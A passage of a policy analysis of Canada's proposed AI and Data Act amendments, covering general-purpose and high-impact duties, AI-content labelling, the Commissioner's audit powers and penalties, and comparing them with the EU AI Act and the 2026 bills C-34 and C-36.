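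A system could have been both general-purpose and high-impact, and both sets of duties would then have applied. For example, a general-purpose language model marketed for drafting emails, writing software and screening job applicants would also have been high-impact because of the last use. ISED expected many suppliers to avoid the high-impact duties by blocking high-impact uses.

### Did the definition cover low-risk systems?

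Sookman thought the definition of a general-purpose system would cover many products that posed little or no risk. His examples included translation services, speech recognition, logo design tools and fitness apps. Translation and speech recognition fit the definition well, since hospitals, airlines and businesses of all kinds use them. A fitness app is a weaker example because it serves one field.

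Amanda Craig of Microsoft similarly argued to the committee that AIDA would treat software for planning delivery routes like software for approving mortgages, and a restaurant chain's inventory system like facial recognition (transcript on openparliament.ca). She also warned that businesses would have to pay for third-party audits of low-risk, general-purpose systems.

Her point about outside assessment was sound, but these were poor examples. An inventory system designed only for restaurants, rather than for many fields, would probably have been neither general-purpose nor high-impact, although a general AI product it was built on might have been covered. Perkins gave an even narrower example at the same hearing, a seafood company in his riding that used AI to tell surf clams from scallops. He thought that selling the system to other companies would make it general-purpose, but it would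 still have had only one purpose.

Todd Bailey, general counsel of Scale AI, a Canadian organisation that supports industrial AI projects, testified in a personal capacity that the focus on general-purpose technology was "a little bit misguided" because smaller models can cause similar or worse harm (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*). AIDA's definition had no minimum size, so it would have covered a small model designed for many uses. His criticism applies better to small, specialised systems outside the schedule, which would have avoided both the general-purpose and the high-impact duties. He was more positive about the high-impact rules, though he thought the definitions needed work.

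Industry did not reject the whole bill. Nicole Janssen, co-chief executive of AltaML, called it "a solid step in the right direction", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Craig also wanted Parliament to proceed, with changes. Foster told the committee that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars, which would be particularly hard on start-ups. Rachel Curran of Meta said the largest companies could afford to comply but might decide not to launch some products in Canada.

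### Identifying AI-generated content and chatbots

Suppliers of general-purpose systems that generated text, images, audio or video would have had to make "best efforts" to let the public identify the output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free software. One method is watermarking, which adds a signal to the output, often an invisible one, that software can detect.

Sookman doubted that watermarking was ready, citing problems with accuracy and robustness and a lack of common standards. ISED agreed that it was still "a work in progress" and said it had chosen a best-efforts standard for this reason. A supplier would not have broken the law just because someone removed a watermark. However, the Act would have let cabinet prescribe specific measures, and suppliers would have had to take all of them.

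A more serious weakness was that the duty covered only general-purpose systems. An app built solely to put people's faces into pornographic videos would probably not have been covered. Sookman noted that the new transparency rules did not address the harm such deepfakes do to the people they depict, and a label would not have prevented that harm. The EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic output whether or not the system is general-purpose.

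Section 6 contained a separate rule for chatbots and other systems that communicate with people. If it was reasonably foreseeable that someone could mistake the system for a human, its operator would have had to ensure that it clearly identified itself as AI without delay. The rule applied to every AI system within AIDA's scope, whatever its risk. Consumer products that people could use only through a physical device, such as a talking toy, were exempt if the device or its packaging carried a prominent notice.

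Sookman worried that constant notices would cause "warning fatigue" and that people would stop paying attention to them. The amendments limited this problem by requiring a notice only where someone was likely to be misled. But as people became used to automated customer service, companies might have disagreed about when notices were no longer necessary.

The Canadian government launched a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI in September 2023. Signatories committed to assess risks, work on ways of detecting generated content and identify systems that people could mistake for humans. Hemmadi reported that the amendments would make some of the code's main commitments compulsory. This mattered most for companies that had not signed. In February 2024, Turnbull asked Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and Google whether they had adopted the code, and none said yes, according to the House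 of Commons transcript. Curran said Meta had asked to join but was told that the code was for Canadian companies only. The others pointed to commitments made at the White House or to work by the G7.

### What the Act left to regulations

The amendments named many more duties than the 2022 bill, but they often left the content to cabinet:

| Subject | Fixed by the Act | Left to regulations |
|---|---|---|
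| Training data | Developers must have measures and keep records | What the measures must be |
| Model cards | Developers must prepare one and pass it on | What it must contain |
| Impact assessments | Suppliers must consider foreseeable uses | How to carry out the assessment |
| Safeguards | Suppliers and operators must adopt and test them | What safeguards are sufficient |
| Human oversight | Systems must allow it and operators must provide it | Which features and how much oversight |
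| Serious harm | Operators must assess, stop and report | The rules for the report |
| AI-generated content | Suppliers must make best efforts to make it identifiable | Any specific techniques |
| Third-party assessment | General-purpose suppliers must obtain one | The method and the assessor's qualifications |
| Existing systems | Companies get time to comply | The deadlines |

Most of the sections also required companies to take "all measures prescribed by regulation", so cabinet could have added duties that Parliament had never considered.

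Sookman objected that regulations would establish all the key obligations, and that the Act contained no principles to guide them. He contrasted it with a British bill that set out principles such as fairness and accountability. He overstated the first point, since the chatbot rule did not depend on regulations, and the duties to test safeguards and to stop a system after serious harm were clear without them. But a software company could not have planned its impact assessment or written a compliant manual from the Act alone. When a member asked Craig whether the text was specific enough for Microsoft to plan its compliance, she called it a high-level structure and said she expected more detail later.

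Meta, by contrast, preferred the vaguer original bill. Curran argued that it would have let Canada adjust its regulations as international standards developed, whereas the amendments committed it to positions that other governments were still discussing. Her argument is reasonable on international alignment, but the original bill would have left even more of the law to cabinet.

### Comparison with the EU's general-purpose rules

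Sookman compared the amendments with the EU AI Act in December 2023, before the EU adopted its final text. He wrote that the EU would not directly target models. The adopted Act does impose duties on providers of general-purpose models, but he was right that most of these duties are much lighter than those Canada proposed.

AIDA would have required every general-purpose AI supplier to assess impacts, reduce risks and hire an outside assessor. It had no open-source exemption and no copyright rules. In the EU, providers of ordinary general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The EU exempts most open-source models from the documentation duties.

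The EU reserves its stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health, security or society as a whole. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks.

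A threshold like this would have spared most small companies in Canada. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. John Weigelt of Microsoft urged the committee to look instead at what models can do, because developers were building powerful models that needed less computing power. The EU's rule partly allows for this, since providers can contest the presumption and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

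AIDA's duties were also narrower in that they focused on individual harm. Gillian Hadfield, who chaired an institute on technology and society at the University of Toronto, criticises this focus in the transcript on openparliament.ca. She wanted Parliament to pass the Act soon, but to add protection against systemic dangers from large models, such as financial instability and election interference. As with social networks, a supplier might have had to record that its chatbot could help someone mislead millions of voters, without having to reduce that risk.

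## The AI and Data Commissioner and the regulator proposed in 2026

Under the bill of June 2022, the minister who promoted Canada's AI industry would also have regulated it. ISED acknowledged in Annex B that critics thought AIDA gave the Minister too many powers and the Commissioner no clear role, and that some saw a conflict of interest between enforcing the Act and developing the economy. A minister trying to persuade an AI company to open a laboratory in Canada, for example, might have been reluctant to order an audit of its products.

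The amendments moved investigative powers to the Commissioner but left the Minister with the power to order a system fixed or shut down. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026 to regulate social media and chatbots, would create a separate commission that could investigate companies, give them orders and fine them.

### How the Commissioner would have investigated

In the earlier example of a software company that sells a hiring tool to a retail chain, section 13 would have allowed the Commissioner to order either company to hand over its accountability framework, even without suspecting wrongdoing. The Commissioner could then have given guidance or recommended corrections, but the company would not have had to accept the recommendations.

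Section 14 dealt with disputes about whether the Act's main duties applied. If the software company said its tool only organised CVs and had no bearing on hiring decisions, the Commissioner could have demanded its assessment and any relevant information. The Commissioner would then have had to tell the company in writing, with reasons, whether the assessment was right. The section did not make this opinion binding, but a company that ignored it would have risked an audit.

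The power mattered because the amendments had dropped the 2022 bill's general duty to assess whether a system was high-impact. Without that duty, some companies might have written down their reasoning only when the Commissioner asked for it.

To start an audit under section 15, the Commissioner needed reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the Act's requirements or was likely to. The Commissioner could then conduct the audit, order the company to audit itself, or order it to hire an independent auditor. The company would have paid in the last two cases. When conducting the audit, the Commissioner could have:

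- entered any place except a home, and used the computers there;
- copied data and taken things away to examine;
- tested an AI system or machine learning model;
- ordered the company to provide specified information, including personal information and business secrets.

Testing would have been particularly useful for a hiring tool. An auditor could have submitted pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's age or sex and compared the scores, without relying on the company's account of its safeguards.

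### Remote access

The Global Network Initiative objected to the Commissioner's power to enter a company's systems remotely. The text treated remote access as entering a place, which the Commissioner could do only for an audit, and beginning an audit required reasonable grounds. Under section 15(2.3), the Commissioner could remotely access a place closed to the public only with the knowledge of its owner or the person in charge, and only for as long as the audit required.

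These limits ruled out secret monitoring, but a company could know about a search without agreeing to it, and the section did not require a judge's warrant. The company also had to give auditors all reasonable assistance. A cloud provider's servers hold data belonging to many other businesses and their customers, so the Initiative had reason to want a stronger safeguard.

### Central or sector regulation

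ISED wanted the Commissioner to be a "central hub" for AI regulation. The amendments to section 26 would have let the Commissioner share information with more bodies, including the federal bank regulator, the Minister of Health and the Minister of Transport, if the information might help them enforce their own laws. A new section 26.1 would have let eight federal bodies, among them the Privacy Commissioner and the Canadian Human Rights Commission, send information to the Commissioner. The two lists of bodies differed. For example, the Commissioner could have shared information with Canada's financial intelligence agency, but section 26.1 would not have let the agency share any in return.

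Section 33.1 allowed the Commissioner to make arrangements to help these regulators. For instance, the Commissioner's technical staff might have helped the Human Rights Commission test a hiring tool for discrimination.

Sookman preferred to have existing regulators oversee AI in their own sectors and a central hub coordinate them. The amendments included the hub but also gave the Commissioner authority over every sector. A bank that used AI to price loans would therefore have answered to the bank regulator for its financial risks and to the Commissioner for its duties under AIDA. The amendments did not require the Commissioner to consult the bank regulator before starting an audit or to rely on that regulator's findings.

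Sookman's model would have suited banking, where the regulator already knows the business. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that gives both tax and relationship advice, because no sector regulator is responsible for the whole product. Employment would also have been difficult, since provinces regulate most of it. A central regulator with a duty to defer to capable sector regulators might have addressed both concerns.

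### What the Minister kept

The Minister would still have designated the Commissioner and kept two powers to intervene directly. After an audit, the Minister could have ordered a company to comply with the Act or remedy a violation or, if neither was possible, to stop supplying or operating the AI system. Even without an audit, the Minister could have ordered a company to withdraw a high-impact or general-purpose system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its use created "a risk of imminent and serious harm".

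Section 33(4) would have given all the Commissioner's powers to the Minister if the Commissioner was absent or incapacitated, or if the Minister had not designated one. This would have kept the Act working during a vacancy, but the section set no time limit, so a minister could have left the post empty and run the investigations.

Section 15.1 offered some protection against political interference. The Minister could ask the Commissioner to audit a company. The Commissioner had to do it if he or she had reasonable grounds, and otherwise had to refuse and give the Minister written reasons. A minister could not, for example, have used an audit to punish a company for criticising the government.

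However, critics mainly worried that a minister would be too lenient with industry, and section 15.1 did little to prevent that. It did not stop a minister from privately discouraging an audit or require the Commissioner to publish reasons for refusing one. The annual report on enforcement, which section 35.1 required the Commissioner to publish by 1 July, might have revealed a long period without audits, but only after the fact.

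### Penalties

None of the Minister's motions changed AIDA's penalties. The maximum fine for a company that breached its duties under sections 6 to 12 was $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. For the most serious offences it was $25 million or 5%, and individuals could have gone to prison for up to five years.

The amendments replaced sections 6 to 12 but kept their numbers, so the fines would have applied to the new duties too. A company whose chatbot did not identify itself as AI could in theory have faced the $10 million maximum. But these fines would have required a prosecution, and the Commissioner could not have imposed them. The Act also allowed for administrative fines, which do not require a criminal trial, but cabinet still had to design the scheme for them.

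### How independent was the Commissioner?

Under the amendments, the Act itself gave the Commissioner the powers to demand documents, question classifications and conduct audits. Delegation mattered only for the powers that the Minister kept. Under the original bill, the Commissioner's powers depended on what the Minister chose to delegate, and a witness still described them that way to the committee on 5 December 2023, a week after the amendments arrived.

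Sookman argued that the amendments did nothing to make the Commissioner independent. This was too sweeping, because the power to refuse the Minister's request for an audit would have given the Commissioner some independence. But he was right that the office lacked institutional independence. ISED conceded that the Commissioner would "still sit within ISED", and the department's employees could have carried out the audits. The amendments also provided no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so a Commissioner who refused the Minister too often could have lost the job.

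### The bills of 2026

The government has not reintroduced AIDA. On 4 June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a national strategy to increase AI literacy and build basic AI infrastructure, as JURIST's *Canada bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator* (2026) reported. Two bills followed within days.

*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 10 June 2026), the Safe Social Media Act, would set up the Digital Safety Commission of Canada to enforce the bill's rules for large social media and chatbot services. *Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 15 June 2026) would replace Canada's private-sector privacy law. It would also rename the commission the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission and put it in charge of private-sector privacy.

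C-34 has made more progress. Second reading debate began on 21 October (Geist, 2026, *Regulator First, Rules Later*), and the bill then went to the House of Commons heritage committee. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government needed opposition votes to pass its changes to AIDA, but it now has a majority and can pass its own changes to C-34 without them.

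C-36 has moved more slowly. Over the summer, the Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) showed no activity after the bill's introduction. On 19 September, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) said the bill's outcome depended on the fall session.

### A separate commission

The new Commission would have more independence and stronger powers than AIDA's Commissioner:

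| | AIDA's Commissioner, as amended | Digital Safety Commission, under C-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The Minister designates a senior official | Cabinet appoints three to five full-time members |
| Job security | No fixed term | Terms of up to five years, and cabinet needs cause to remove a member |
| Staff | Employees of the Minister's department | Its own employees |
| Entry, including remote access | Reasonable grounds for an audit | A warrant or the occupant's consent |
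| Orders to comply | The Minister issues them | The Commission issues them |
| Administrative fines | Left to regulations | Up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater |
| Annual report | The Commissioner publishes it online | The responsible minister presents it to Parliament |

C-34 would let the Commission treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. An operator that disobeyed a Commission order could also be prosecuted and fined up to $20 million or 5% of its global revenue, whichever is greater. The bill provides no prison terms for these offences.

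Requiring a warrant or consent would largely address the Global Network Initiative's objection to AIDA. Inspectors could still demand documents without either, but they would have to ask the company for them.

Cabinet would keep considerable influence. It would choose the chair and decide how many users a service needs before the main duties apply, and it could suspend members in exceptional circumstances. Until the chair and at least two other members were in office, the chair alone could exercise all the Commission's powers.

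### Reactions to the new regulator

The strongest objections to the Commission's structure concern privacy. Geist (2026), in *Canada’s Digital Super-Regulator*, called C-36 "a serious downgrade in independence". The current Privacy Commissioner is an agent of Parliament who is confirmed by both houses and reports directly to them. C-36 would transfer the Commissioner's private-sector work to a cabinet-appointed member of the new Commission. Geist could find no comparable democracy that gives one body responsibility for both online harms and private-sector privacy. He also asked whether the change could endanger the EU's recognition of Canadian privacy law, which depends on an independent regulator.

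According to Fasken (2026), this member of the Commission would investigate complaints, and the company or complainant could ask the Commission to review the member's decision. WeirFoulds noted that a further review would be available in the Federal Court.

The Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, nevertheless welcomed the bill, according to JURIST. The Commission can therefore be an improvement on AIDA, which would have relied on a departmental official, but a loss for privacy law, which an officer of Parliament oversees.

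The old conflict-of-interest complaint has also returned. OpenMedia's campaign page, *Fix Bill C-36*, objects that the Commission would report to Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, who is also trying to attract foreign AI investors. C-34 does not settle this. It lists the Commission under the Minister of Canadian Heritage for financial administration and lets cabinet designate the responsible minister. But Solomon sponsors C-36, so the concern about privacy enforcement is reasonable. He could not, however, issue or block the Commission's orders the way AIDA's Minister controlled orders to companies. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* reports that OpenMedia asked the heritage committee in November to strengthen the Commission's independence.

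C-34 has revived another argument about AIDA. Geist counted roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet or to a Commission that does not yet exist. When an MP asked what standards would exempt a platform from the bill's ban on accounts for children under 16, Culture Minister Marc Miller replied that the regulator would write the guidelines. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, suggested a partial solution to the committee, MediaPolicy.ca reported. She wanted the bill itself to require companies' safety plans to cover addictive design, recommendation systems and content moderation, so that companies would know what to prepare for.

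### Chatbots

C-34 would regulate chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user. A service would be covered if it had enough users to meet a threshold set by cabinet, or if cabinet designated it because it posed a significant risk of harm. Operators would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot:

- passes itself off as human;
- poses as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and gives advice that users might rely on;
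- uses manipulation to build an emotional attachment that could lead someone to withdraw from other people;
- encourages suicide, self-harm or serious violence.

If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. Operators would also have to assess the risks, measure how well their safeguards worked and publish a digital safety plan.

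AIDA's notice rule would have covered more chatbots than C-34 but required much less. It could have applied to a small retailer's customer service bot, which C-34 would probably not cover. For a popular companion app, though, C-34 would require much more than a notice. AIDA's amendments would have required suppliers of general-purpose chatbots to reduce the risk of psychological harm, but they did not say what a chatbot should do when a user was in crisis.

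### Synthetic content

AIDA would have made suppliers of general-purpose systems responsible for identifying AI-generated content, whereas C-34 would require social media platforms to label realistic synthetic images, video and audio as far as is reasonable. The Commission would consider whether detection was technically feasible and whether a platform was wrongly labelling authentic recordings.

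The approaches would have complemented each other, since a platform can label an image more reliably if the generator has already marked it. C-34 does not require generators to add marks and, unlike the amendments, does not cover text.

C-34 does more for victims of sexual deepfakes than AIDA's labelling rule would have done. Its definition of intimate content communicated without consent includes AI-generated images that people are likely to mistake for real recordings. When a user reports such an image, a regulated platform would normally have 24 hours to block access to it in Canada while it makes a decision.

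### High-impact uses

Several ideas from the amendments reappear in C-34, including risk assessments, tests of safeguards, published plain-language information and a ban on chatbots misleading people about being human. This overlap does not prove that the amendments influenced the bill. Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act* traces C-34 to the Online Harms Act of 2024, which listed the same seven categories of harmful content.

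Neither bill contains general duties for high-impact uses of AI. According to WeirFoulds, C-36 would require organisations to describe their use of automated decision systems in their privacy policies. The privacy part of Bill C-27 contained a similar requirement, so the idea did not come from AIDA. The requirement would probably not help the retail chain's job applicants, because federal privacy law covers applicants' data only at federally regulated businesses, such as banks and airlines, and C-36 keeps that limit. Neither C-34 nor C-36 would require the software company to assess the tool for discrimination before selling it, or give the Commission AIDA's power to test the tool for bias in an audit.
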